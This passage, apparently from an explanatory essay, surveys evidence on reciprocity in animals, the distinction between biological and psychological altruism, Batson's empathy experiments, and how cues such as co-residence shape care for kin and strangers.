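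The decisive experiment would prevent a bat from repaying a donor and test whether that donor then gives it less food. Carter and colleagues were still calling for this experiment in 2020. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* describes a related 2015 experiment in which researchers fasted 14 females and temporarily kept their past donors from feeding them. The food received fell less for females that had earlier fed more non-relatives. Helping non-relatives therefore seems to give a bat more potential donors, but this result does not show that bats withhold food from those that fail to repay.

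### Cleaner fish

Client fish benefit when a cleaner fish eats their parasites, but the cleaner prefers their protective mucus. A bite of mucus makes the client jolt, so observers can see when a cleaner cheats. Clients that can visit several cleaners respond by swimming away, and those with access to only one usually chase it.

Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, modelled a single visit. As the cleaner removes parasites, mucus should become more tempting because less other food is left. But the client also has less to gain by staying, so it should leave more readily after a bite. The model predicts that the second effect is stronger, so cleaners cheat less as the visit goes on, even if the two fish never meet again.

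Researchers filmed two species of cleaner fish in French Polynesia and compared the time before a client's first jolt with the time between its first and second. They also gave 12 captive fish of each species a plate with 15 flakes of ordinary food and three pieces of prawn, which the fish preferred. Eating prawn could make the experimenter take the plate away. Both tests supported the prediction. The field sample included only visits with at least two jolts, so it left out clients that fled after the first, but the laboratory test did not depend on clients' patience. One of the species roves over a large area and has little chance of meeting a particular client again, yet it showed the same pattern. People in repeated games tend to do the opposite and cooperate less as the end approaches. Cleaning visits differ from those games in that the client can leave at any moment and only the cleaner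 can cheat.

Reputation matters to cleaners too. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* describes an experiment in which clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one they had not seen with a client. The clients may have been avoiding an unknown cleaner more than rewarding a cooperative one. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) reports that cleaners from crowded reefs generally cooperate more when other clients are watching, but some stroke a small client to attract a bystander and then bite the bystander.

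Clients acquire reputations as well. *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating* (Truskanov, Emery and Bshary, 2020) describes experiments in which young cleaners cooperated more after watching model clients flee from a cheating adult. The young cleaners also preferred clients they had seen tolerate cheating, so a client that tolerates one cheating cleaner may attract others.

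### Whether reciprocity is rare in other animals

In 2009 the British zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock argued that firm evidence of reciprocity outside humans is rare and that other explanations fit most cases better. These include coercion and pseudo-reciprocity, in which an animal gains from helping a partner because of something the partner does for its own benefit, as when a helper at the nest gains from living in a larger group. *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, calls the question unsettled but finds biologists increasingly willing to consider such alternatives.

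It is hard to tell whether pied flycatchers reciprocate help. In a 2008 experiment, Indrikis Krams and colleagues gave 32 pairs the chance to mob an owl near neighbours that had helped them before or near neighbours that had not. Thirty pairs joined the earlier helpers, none joined the others, and two stayed at home. This looks like reciprocity, but *Game theory in biology* notes that birds that join a mob run less risk than those that start it, and that other species often join in too, which would be surprising if the birds were keeping track of favours.

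The strongest recent evidence for reciprocal helping comes from superb starlings in Kenya, which breed in groups of relatives and non-relatives. Earl, Carter and colleagues followed the starlings for 20 years and recorded 563 birds helping at 410 nests (*A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, 2025). The starlings often switched between breeding and helping. In 142 of the 528 pairs that had the opportunity, each bird helped at the other's nest, on average 272 days apart. After allowing for kinship, birds in these pairs helped each other at about 2.7 times the rate of other pairs.

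Earl and colleagues argue that biologists may have missed reciprocity because it takes so long to detect. In their data, a preference for kin was clear after three breeding seasons, but reciprocity took at least 27 to detect. They also think many researchers looked only for strict tit-for-tat and assumed that evidence of kin selection or pseudo-reciprocity counted against reciprocity, though all three can operate together. Reciprocity also does not require animals to keep careful track of help given and received, since an animal can learn to avoid partners it associates with bad experiences.

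These are good reasons not to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that reciprocity is rare, but they do not show that it is common. The main starling analysis counted help in either direction at any time, so it cannot show that receiving help caused a bird to give it. Two birds might instead help each other because each gains from the other's survival. Earl and colleagues accept that only experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

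### What reciprocity requires of the parties

For cooperation to last, each partner must stand to lose something from the other's response to cheating. This is usually the value of future meetings, so Axelrod and Hamilton expected cooperation to weaken when a partner is old or ill. They speculated that this might explain why some normally harmless gut bacteria contribute to infection after a severe wound. Cleaners serve ocean-going clients, although Axelrod and Hamilton thought cleaning was unknown in the open sea, where fish rarely meet twice. The model of Pessina and colleagues shows that repeated decisions within one visit can sustain cooperation in place of repeated visits.

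The response also has to reach the right individual. People can recognise many faces, and bats and starlings seem to keep track of particular partners. Where animals can't do this, location may be enough to identify a partner, since whoever sings from the next territory is probably the usual neighbour. Territorial birds react more aggressively to a stranger's song than to a neighbour's. A hermit crab that carries the same sea anemone everywhere doesn't need to recognise it. When partners change constantly, individuals have to rely on reputation, and its accuracy depends on what bystanders see.

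Finally, the injured party must be able to withhold help, leave or retaliate. A client fish that could neither flee nor chase a cleaner would have no way to deter it from cheating. A fig tree can respond to cheating without memory or recognition. Fig wasps pollinate its flowers but also lay eggs in them. If a wasp lays eggs in nearly all the flowers of a young fig without pollinating enough of them, many trees drop the fig, and the wasp's offspring die.

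Reciprocity gives no reason to help someone who can never repay or retaliate if nobody else will learn how they were treated. People sometimes help strangers in this position anyway.

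## Whether evolved altruism is altruism of motive

Someone who helps a stranger who can never repay them may care about the stranger, or may only want something for themselves, such as relief from guilt. We cannot tell which from Hamilton's rule or the theory of reciprocity, because they concern biological altruism, which depends only on how a behaviour affects fitness. Psychological altruism, which is wanting another's good for its own sake, can occur without biological altruism, and vice versa.

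| | Actor wants the other's good for its own sake | Actor has no such desire |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological altruism** | A young woman drowns while rescuing a friend's child because she wants the child to live | A sterile ant rears the queen's offspring |
| **Not biological altruism** | A parent nurses a sick child out of love | A shopkeeper gives honest change to keep customers |

An ant has few, if any, motives. Nursing a sick child usually raises a parent's own fitness, yet the parent may want the child to recover for the child's own sake. Some people also use "altruism" for any behaviour that benefits others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a mother bear risks her life to protect her cubs, but calling this altruism in that sense does not imply that she acts for their sake.

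### From selfish genes to selfish people

The idea that genes are selfish has led some people to conclude that humans must be selfish too. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The alleles people carry today are mostly those whose effects spread copies of them in the past.
2. These alleles helped to build human motives.
3. Human motives therefore aim at spreading one's own alleles, or at one's own advantage.

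The first two statements are true, but the third does not follow from them. It confuses why selection favoured a motive with what the person who has it wants. A mother may want her daughter to recover because such desires helped her ancestors' alleles to spread, but she still wants the recovery itself. The same reasoning would imply that a gull that removes eggshells from its nest is trying to deceive predators.

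The third statement also treats two different aims as selfish. Someone who actually wanted to spread her own alleles might give up her life for three siblings, and we wouldn't usually call that selfish.

Another version of the argument mistakenly draws a conclusion about motives from a premise about biological altruism. On this view, selection should have removed altruists because they leave fewer offspring, so apparent altruists must be selfish underneath. The American biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." But even if every helpful act raised the helper's fitness, helpers could still care about the people they helped.

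The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argue that a desire's origin matters in another way. They call a desire for another's good "classical" altruism if it arose by accident or came from a mechanism that selection favoured for its benefits to others. They call it "non-classical" if it came from a mechanism, such as learning from rewards, that selection favoured only because it raised its bearer's own fitness. This is a useful way to distinguish the desires by their history, but both kinds are desires for another's good.

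### Ultimate and instrumental desires

A person has an instrumental desire because they believe satisfying it will help satisfy another desire. For example, a father who wants his daughter's fever to fall and believes that a pharmacy sells the right medicine will want to go to the pharmacy. A person with an ultimate desire wants its object for its own sake, so the desire does not come from this kind of reasoning. Despite its name, an ultimate desire is part of the proximate explanation of a behaviour, not the ultimate one.

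The father's desire for his daughter to recover could also be instrumental. He might want her to get better only to end the distress her illness causes him. Psychological egoism is the claim that all our ultimate desires are self-interested, so we want others to do well only as a means to our own good. Psychological altruism is the claim that people have at least some ultimate desires for the well-being of others, even if many of their other ultimate desires are selfish.

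Hedonism is a narrower form of egoism which holds that people ultimately want only to feel pleasure and avoid pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* also distinguishes psychological egoism from ethical egoism, the view that people ought to be self-interested.

Egoism and the claim that people are sometimes altruistic could both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that someone might have an ultimate desire to do their duty or to preserve great works of art. These desires are neither self-interested nor desires for another person's well-being.

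A common argument for egoism is that people enjoy helping, so they must do it for the enjoyment. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, reply that people tend to feel pleased when they get what they want. A father who wants his daughter to recover will be happy when she does, but that does not mean he wanted her to recover so that he could be happy. Psychological altruism does not require sacrifice. Someone who hugs a sad friend gives up nothing, but may still want only to comfort the friend.

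### Sober and Wilson's argument from reliability

In *Unto Others*, their book on group selection, Sober and Wilson also argue that natural selection is unlikely to have given people purely egoistic motives. They focus on parental care, which lets them avoid the dispute over biological altruism. Their argument, which Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, reconstructs in detail, has the following steps:

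1. Human children need years of care, and parents who do not provide it risk having no grandchildren. Selection therefore probably shaped the mechanism that makes parents provide care.
2. In humans, this mechanism works through desires. Parents want their children to do well.
3. This desire could be ultimate, or it could be instrumental to gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. Parents could also have both kinds of motive.
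4. If several mechanisms are available and take similar resources to build and maintain, selection will tend to favour the most reliable one.
5. There is no reason to think that an ultimate desire for a child's welfare was less available than a hedonistic mechanism, or that it needed more resources.
6. Parents with such an ultimate desire would provide care more reliably than purely hedonistic parents.
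7. Selection therefore probably gave parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, perhaps alongside hedonistic motives.

Most of the dispute is about the sixth step. A hedonistic parent helps her child to end the distress that the child's trouble causes her. She must notice that the child needs help, feel distressed, and believe that helping will end the distress. A parent who cares directly about the child needs only to notice the problem and work out how to help.

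Sober and Wilson give several reasons why the hedonistic parent would be less reliable. First, a parent might sometimes notice that a child is in trouble without feeling distressed. Second, the feelings have to be strong enough to outweigh other pleasures, such as eating chocolate ice cream, which would take "tricky engineering". Third, a parent with both altruistic and hedonistic motives has a backup. If each motive worked independently nine times in ten, at least one would work 99 times in 100.

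Fourth, a hedonistic parent who helps a child and still feels bad may conclude that helping does not bring relief, and so become less willing to help next time. An ultimate desire for the child's welfare does not depend on any belief about relief, so this disappointment would not weaken it.

### Stich's objections

The American philosopher Stephen Stich thinks the first three reasons are weak. Selection has produced many important mechanisms that work through feelings, even though those feelings sometimes fail to occur. It has also produced the necessary differences in their strength, such as making fear much stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. The philosopher Edouard Machery added that altruistic parents would also need careful tuning, because their other ultimate desires could compete with their concern for their children.

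Backups use resources, and selection often doesn't produce them. People, for example, have only one heart and one liver. Sober and Wilson would need to show that a second motive for parental care was worth the resources it used.

Stich takes the argument about learning much more seriously. A parent could come to doubt that helping relieves distress because of misleading evidence or a mistaken theory, and a hedonistic system would then produce care only by accident. But he replies that selection could have fixed the belief so that learning would not change it. He calls belief-like states that resist evidence and usually escape introspection "sub-doxastic". In Noam Chomsky's theory of language, for example, speakers follow grammatical rules that they cannot state, and false beliefs about the rules do not change how they speak.

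If the assumption that helping relieves distress were stored in this way, parents would keep it even when helping brought no relief. Their desire to help would still be instrumental, but it would be as stable as an ultimate desire, so direct care would have no advantage in reliability for selection to favour. Stich concludes only that the evolutionary argument leaves open the possibility that parents are egoists.

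Schulz replied to Stich in 2011, defending the view that evolutionary theory supports psychological altruism. He later argued that caring about others directly is more efficient, because the individual does not have to keep working out how helping them would serve its own ends.

Stich's objection shows that selection could have made parental care reliable without producing an ultimate desire to help the child. But he offers no evidence that parents have a fixed assumption that helping will relieve their own distress. He shows only that the mind seems to contain similar states in other areas. A parent with this assumption would also be hard to distinguish from one who cares directly, since she would keep helping even after learning that it brought her no relief. General arguments about selection are therefore unlikely to settle the question without evidence about how human motivation works.

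### Batson's test with electric shocks

A single act of help rarely reveals the helper's ultimate desire. The seventeenth-century biographer John Aubrey recorded that Thomas Hobbes once gave money to a beggar and explained that it relieved both the beggar's distress and his own at seeing it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*). To find out which relief Hobbes ultimately wanted, we would need a situation in which he could relieve his own distress without helping the beggar.

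Batson and Shaw illustrate the method with an office story. Suzie suddenly becomes attentive to her wealthy colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Her father then gives her two tickets to the concert, and she invites John instead. Frank can now infer that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

The American psychologist Daniel Batson has used this method since the 1980s to test the empathy-altruism hypothesis. By empathy he means feelings such as sympathy and compassion for someone who is suffering. The hypothesis is that empathy produces an ultimate desire to relieve that person's suffering. Its main rival, the aversive-arousal explanation, is that empathy is unpleasant and people help to make it stop.

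In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she performed a task. Elaine was working with the researchers, and the video was a recording. After the second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the student watching to consider taking her place.

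The researchers varied two things:

- **Empathy.** Before the video, each student read a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled out. Her answers were either very similar to the student's own, to produce high empathy, or very different, to produce low empathy.
- **Ease of escape.** Some students could leave at once if they refused to take Elaine's place. Others would have to watch eight more trials.

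If empathy made students help only to end their own distress, many of those with high empathy should have left when escape was easy. If it made them want to relieve Elaine's suffering, they should have offered to help whether escape was easy or hard, because leaving would not have relieved it. Each of the four conditions had 11 students.

| Students who agreed to take Elaine's place | Escape easy | Escape hard |
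|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| High empathy | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Students with low empathy behaved as if they mainly wanted to stop watching. Those with high empathy usually offered to help even when they were free to leave, as the empathy-altruism hypothesis predicts.

The groups were very small, but Batson and his colleagues ran six experiments of this kind, with two situations of need and two ways of making escape easy or hard. Five gave the same pattern. In the other, the researchers told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those with high empathy tended to leave when escape was easy. Batson's hypothesis allows for this, since a desire to avoid severe pain can outweigh an altruistic desire. But because the hypothesis fits either result, that experiment gives it little support. The result also suggests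 that the altruistic desire, if it exists, is not very strong towards strangers.

Another objection is that students with high empathy may have expected to keep thinking about Elaine after they left. In that case, leaving would not have ended their distress, so even egoists would have helped. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easy people expected it to be to stop thinking about the other person. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected this to be fairly easy.

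That result makes relief from distress a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out the kind of mechanism Stich described. Someone with a fixed assumption that only helping will end their distress may still help even when told that they will soon forget.

### Disapproval, guilt and sadness

People might also help because they fear disapproval, and they might expect more disapproval for ignoring someone they feel empathy for. To test this, Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) gave students notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet, then offered them the chance to spend time with her. To vary empathy, they asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read her notes objectively.

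The researchers used sealed envelopes and anonymous questionnaires with some students so that nobody would know whether they had turned down Janet, the person in need. Other students knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out. Students with high empathy offered more time than those with low empathy in both conditions, so fear of disapproval did not explain the effect of empathy.

People can feel guilty about refusing to help even if no one else knows. Batson and his colleagues tested whether guilt motivates helping by giving some participants a good excuse for refusing, such as learning that most people already asked had said no. An excuse should make refusal easier for someone who helps mainly to avoid guilt. It reduced helping among people with low empathy but had much less effect on those with high empathy. This counts against guilt as the main motive in the high-empathy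 group, though the same excuse may not satisfy everyone.

The evidence on sadness was more mixed. Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others to feel better themselves. They gave some participants a placebo and told them it would temporarily keep their mood from changing, so they would not expect helping to improve it. Participants with high empathy then helped less, as the sadness explanation predicts. But in later experiments by Batson and his colleagues, participants with high empathy still tended to help even when they expected something else to improve their mood soon.

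In 1990 John Dovidio and colleagues tested whether empathy makes people want to help in general or only with a particular problem. Participants focused on one of two problems that a young woman faced. Those with high empathy were more likely to help, but only with the problem that had aroused their empathy. If they had just wanted to feel better, helping with the other problem should have worked nearly as well.

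### Merging of self and other

Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection in 1997, arguing that people help those they feel close to because they come to see the other person as partly themselves. If so, the distinction between egoism and altruism no longer holds. Participants chose from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees to show their relationship with the person in need, and rated how readily they would use the word "we" to describe it. In three studies, this measure of "oneness" seemed to explain helping better than empathy did.

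Batson and his colleagues criticised the methods and ran two experiments of their own in the same year. They found a clear effect of empathy after correcting what they considered the problems.

Another problem is that choosing overlapping circles or saying "we" shows that people feel close or similar, not that they believe they are one person. A woman who saves money for her own old age is not being altruistic, because she is the future recipient. Helping a friend would be selfish in the same way only if she believed that she and the friend were one person. The philosopher Joshua May observes that anyone who thought they existed in two bodies would seem delusional. The studies may show that closeness matters more than Batson thought, without showing that people who help close friends are helping themselves.

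### Replication

Most of these experiments were small, and many small psychology studies have not held up when repeated. The best evidence that the basic effect is real comes from William McAuliffe and colleagues, who registered their plans before testing 680 people online in 2018 and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping.

McAuliffe and colleagues also found that people asked to imagine another's feelings report more empathy than people told to remain objective mainly because the instruction to remain objective reduces empathy. Asking people to imagine another's feelings, which psychologists had assumed increases empathy, may have little or no effect. The experiment with Janet may therefore compare people's ordinary response with a deliberately detached one.

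Egoists can accept that empathy leads to helping, so confirming this link does not settle what motivates the help. The case against egoism depends on experiments that vary escape, secrecy, excuses and mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, revised in 2025, does not cite a similarly large replication of the original escape experiments.

### Explanations that remain

Batson argued in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for all the findings, and he tentatively concluded that empathy produces altruistic motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers his case strong against several forms of egoism but incomplete. For instance, some participants may have helped because they feared God would punish them otherwise, even when sealed envelopes hid their decisions from other people.

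Sober and Wilson were more pessimistic about such experiments. They argued that an egoist can always invent another psychological reward to explain why someone helped (reported in Brunero 2002, *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*). This is true, but the experiments are still useful. They tested the most natural egoistic explanations, relief from distress and fear of disapproval, and the predictions of both failed. An egoist who keeps adding rewards without saying how to detect them no longer has a testable explanation.

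Ruling out egoism would still not establish altruism. People learn many norms from those around them, and some people may have an ultimate desire to follow a norm of helping. They would help Elaine whether or not escape was easy, but not for her sake. Batson said there was no clear evidence for or against ultimate desires to uphold moral principles, and his experiments did not test for other norms.

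Some helping may not come from an ultimate desire. In 2015 Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett proposed that people sometimes help out of habit because helping was rewarded in the past, even if it no longer is. They also proposed that selection may have built in some helpful responses directly. Someone who helps in either way is not pursuing their own good or anyone else's at that moment.

Studying young children reduces some of these influences but does not remove them. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of about 18 months would cross a room, without a reward, to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped, even if they had to stop playing with a new toy. In another study, rewards seemed to make children less willing to help later. Children this young probably do not manage their reputations in a sophisticated way. But adults may have praised them for helping before,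 and the researchers did not rule out egoistic motives as thoroughly as Batson did.

Current evidence makes it likely that people who feel empathy are motivated by more than a wish to escape their own distress or avoid disapproval. It does not show whether they ultimately want the other person's good or want to follow a norm, and it comes mostly from studies of students helping strangers, not of parents caring for their children. Stich (2013), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, argued that it may be too early to ask how psychological altruism evolved, because its existence is far from clear.

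## Why selection produces care for others instead of a desire to spread genes

People may help others for the others' sake or to relieve their own distress, but hardly ever to spread their own genes. Concern for others and the wish for relief are proxy motives, as are hunger and fear of heights. A proxy motive is one that selection favoured because acting on it used to spread genes, although its goal is something else.

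Selection has favoured desires for things that animals can perceive, rather than a desire to spread genes, because no animal knows how to spread its genes. A person who always knew how, and wanted to above all else, would presumably leave more copies of their genes than someone who merely loved their children.

### Why selection works through cues

Selection acts on the results of behaviour. If an allele makes mothers comfort crying babies, and more of those babies survive, the allele spreads whether the mothers act from tenderness or from a calculation about genes. The motive matters to selection only through the behaviour it causes and the resources a mother's body uses to build and run the mechanism behind it.

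A parent who calculated how best to spread their genes would go wrong far more often than one who acted from tenderness, because nobody can perceive fitness when choosing what to do. An act's effect on the number of surviving offspring appears years later, mixed with the effects of luck. Suppose a food raises a child's chance of reaching adulthood from 50% to 51%. A parent of six could never notice this, and a researcher would need records of tens of thousands of children to be sure of it. But an allele for liking the food would occur in many thousands of children over the generations, and a 2% relative advantage in survival is enough for it to spread. The American anthropologist Donald Symons argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that a correlation with reproductive success that is too small to detect can still matter greatly over evolutionary time.

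Relatedness is just as hard to perceive, and an individual cannot learn from experience which cues predict it. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) points out that learning this would require already knowing who one's relatives are. Selection can favor reliable cues instead, because alleles that direct help by a reliable cue spread more than alleles that direct it by a misleading one.

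Responding to simple cues was enough, as long as those cues usually correlated with fitness. Sweet food usually contained energy, and the newborn at a mother's breast was usually her own.

### Executing adaptations

An adaptation is a feature that selection built because it solved a recurring problem for an organism's ancestors. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the American anthropologist John Tooby and psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that we should think of organisms as "adaptation-executers", not "fitness-maximizers". Past selection built the mechanisms that produce an organism's behaviour, but it does not guide that behaviour now. To explain why Susan salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism gives her a taste for salt, and how that taste suited her ancestors' need for salt and their chances of finding it. It would be a mistake to ask how the salt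 increases her fitness.

They expected people to have goals like "stay warm" or "protect your infant", and thought it was probably impossible to build a goal like "maximize your fitness" into any mind. This seems too strong, since a biologist who understood the goal could decide to pursue it. But she would still have to work out which of today's choices would leave more descendants, and she couldn't learn that from the goal itself. Symons compares the goal to a chess program that contains only the rule "win".

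Symons wrote that fitness maximising is "instantiated nowhere, neither in the design nor in the designer". People have no drive to maximise fitness, and natural selection has no aims. He therefore disliked describing childless or self-destructive behaviour as "off track", because the phrase implies a goal that never existed.

Many behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour suits an animal's surroundings, treat animals as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) quotes the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who thought social behaviour varies within a species because animals apply one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances.

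The best evidence for this approach is how well animals adjust to their circumstances. In one species of cleaner fish, a female turns into a male when she becomes the largest fish in her group. Under the marginal value theorem, a forager should leave a patch of food once it yields less per minute than the area as a whole, and human foragers roughly do this. Researchers can often predict such behaviour by assuming that animals maximise, without knowing anything about their brains. Hamilton reasoned about inclusive fitness in the same way.

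Tooby and Cosmides accept the assumption as an aid to thinking, provided biologists remember it is a metaphor. In their account, the cleaner fish follows a built-in rule to become male if it is the largest. Both descriptions can be right, since the metaphor gives the ultimate explanation and the rule gives the proximate one. They also lead to the same predictions when conditions resemble those in which the mechanism evolved.

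The predictions differ when there is a mismatch, meaning that conditions have changed since selection favoured a trait, so the trait no longer has its old effect. Israeli kibbutzim, for example, raised unrelated children together in small nursery groups. As adults, these children showed little sexual interest in one another, though they were suitable partners. Someone who assumes that people maximise fitness might look for a hidden benefit, perhaps that a spouse who has not known you since infancy is easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides complain that one can always construct such an account. They propose instead that people lose sexual interest in those they grew up with, which prevented inbreeding when childhood companions were usually siblings.

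Drug use is another example. Symons describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, some of whom walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day to get tobacco and cannabis. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to obtain wives. If people act on feelings that evolved before these drugs were available, there is no reason to expect smoking to increase fitness, whereas the view that people are fitness-maximisers needs a special explanation for this behaviour.

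### How people detect their siblings

Lieberman and colleagues tested whether people have a mechanism for detecting siblings, and whether it affects both generosity and sexual aversion. They proposed that the mind keeps an estimate of relatedness, the "kinship index", for each familiar person. A higher estimate should make us more willing to help that person and more disgusted by the idea of sex with them.

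They expected the estimate to depend on two cues. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child wasn't alive when their mother cared for an older sibling as a newborn, so they must rely on a weaker cue, such as how many years the two children live together while growing up. Parents keep their children close, so children who share a home for many years are usually siblings.

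More than 600 people answered questions about their families. In one group, 154 people reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month, and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Others ranked 19 wrongs, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister, or rated how disgusting they would find sexual contact with their own sibling.

Among people who had not seen their mother care for a sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling longer were more generous towards them, more disgusted by the thought of sex with them, and harsher in judging incest between other people. Among people who had seen their mother care for the newborn, generosity and disgust were high however long the siblings had lived together.

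The table gives the correlations for older siblings, the only people who could have had both cues. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Cue | Generosity to sibling (128 pairs) | Moral opposition to incest (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw mother care for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| The same, after allowing for years together | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Years lived together | 0.24 | 0.18 |
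| The same, after allowing for seeing the newborn | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Once an older sibling has the better cue, the number of years the siblings have spent together makes almost no further difference to the older sibling's generosity or moral judgement. These two responses otherwise have little in common, so the shared pattern suggests that a single estimate of relatedness may well influence both.

The number of years people had lived with a sibling predicted most of the measures better than their beliefs about relatedness did. It predicted generosity and sexual aversion even towards siblings they believed to be adopted or step-siblings, so people can have sibling feelings towards someone they know is not a genetic relative.

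These are correlations, and some rest on few cases. About 84% of older siblings had seen their mother with the newborn, so if that share held among the 128 pairs, only about 20 lacked the cue. Lieberman and colleagues also inferred the cue from people's answers, counting it as present if the siblings had lived together since the younger one's birth and the older was certain they had the same mother. The measure therefore includes a belief, but it still predicted generosity after they controlled for beliefs separately.

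Another possibility is that children who live together for longer come from more stable or traditional families, which might teach them to be generous and to disapprove of incest. Lieberman and colleagues argued against this because moral opposition to incest increased with years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling but not a same-sex one. However, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found the reverse, in a sample its researchers considered too small for further analysis.

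Other studies support parts of the theory. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* reports that living together affected sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) reports that men who lacked the newborn cue were more averse to sibling incest if their sister was within about three years of their own age. This supports the cue's importance but also suggests that early childhood matters most, which Lieberman and colleagues had doubted. The evidence that people treat a shared upbringing as a sign of kinship is stronger than the evidence for the exact mechanism.

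### Oxytocin and parental care

Parental care also depends on cues, and part of the chemistry involved is oxytocin, a hormone that mammals release during birth and nursing. In 1979 Cort Pedersen and Arthur Prange injected oxytocin into the brains of virgin female rats, and many began to care for other rats' pups. In sheep, oxytocin released in the brain during birth helps a ewe bond with a lamb, whose smell she soon learns. The evidence in people is less direct, because it comes largely from correlations between parents' hormone levels and their behavior with their babies.

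Oxytocin can direct a ewe's care to her own lamb without carrying any information about the lamb's alleles, because she is usually next to it just after giving birth.

### When help departs from what selection favoured

Genes influence people's love for their families, and selection on genes produced their tendency to help kin. If a girl feeds her baby brother and *rb* exceeds *c*, the alleles that contribute to her care gain copies.

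She still cares about her brother, not her alleles. As with any proxy motive, this does not mean anything has gone wrong.

Her behaviour departs from what selection favoured only if the feeling makes her help outside the conditions in which it evolved. To show this, we need to know that conditions have changed in a way that removes the old benefit. Helping a non-relative is not sufficient evidence, because it may be an occasional mistake under a rule that is still beneficial on average, as with the tits that feed unrelated chicks and the warblers that feed a cuckoo.

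### Adopting unrelated children

People who adopt a stranger's child spend years caring for someone no more likely than average to carry their alleles. Kangaroos that adopt unrelated young probably do so by mistake, but human adoptive parents know the child is not their genetic offspring and love the child anyway. Feeding, holding and living with a child seem to be enough to produce parental feelings, much as living together produces sibling feelings towards an adopted brother.

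In 2007 Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell found that American couples who had adopted invested at least as much time and money in their young children as couples raising their biological children. Adoptive parents are not typical, since they want a child badly enough to apply, are screened by agencies, and tend to be better off. The study therefore cannot show how most people would treat an unrelated child, but it shows that parents can care fully for a child who is not genetically related to them.

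Some human adoption fits what selection favoured. In 1980 the anthropologist Joan Silk found that adopters in several Pacific island societies usually took in the children of close relatives, as we would expect from kin selection. Adopting a stranger's child through an agency is different, because living near the child's family no longer makes it likely that the child is kin.

The loss of fitness from adopting also varies. A couple who cannot have children lose no offspring by adopting, though they might otherwise have done more for their nieces and nephews. The clearest case of people acting against the spread of their own genes is a fertile couple who adopt a stranger's child instead of having another of their own.

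### Contraception

People's use of contraception is good evidence that they don't have a strong desire to spread their genes. For most of human history, sexual desire led to children whether or not a couple wanted them, so selection did not have to produce a strong desire for as many children as possible. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having a child.

Symons observed that people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could. Most have heard of couples with ordinary incomes and very large families, yet few copy them.

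Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson found in 2012 that Swedes who had fewer children also had fewer descendants in later generations, even though children from smaller families did better at school and earned more. They used records of about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Their finding is evidence against the idea that people still maximise fitness when they have small families, because each child gets a better start and the parents end up with more grandchildren.

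Contraception makes small families easier to have but does not explain why people want them. Parents may want their children to do well, or want time and money for other things. These desires could have increased fitness when success and wealth let people raise more children, but they can reduce fitness when people spend the same wealth on only two children.

### Generosity to strangers

People also help strangers when they can expect nothing in return. *Why humans might help strangers* gives examples such as giving up a seat on a bus, carrying a pram down stairs and donating to charity. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* adds tipping a waiter in a foreign town you will never visit again.

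Economists study this with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of real money between themselves and an anonymous stranger they meet only once. The stranger is not kin, cannot repay the gift and cannot tell anyone who gave it. Dictators still commonly leave around 30% of the money, according to Reason's *Why Are People "Irrationally" Generous to Strangers?*

One explanation for generosity that can't be repaid is evolutionary mismatch. Our ancestors lived in small groups and travelled on foot, so they would often have met the same people again, and neighbours would have heard how they behaved. Generous feelings that increased fitness in those conditions would still operate in a laboratory where the experimenter has ruled out repayment.

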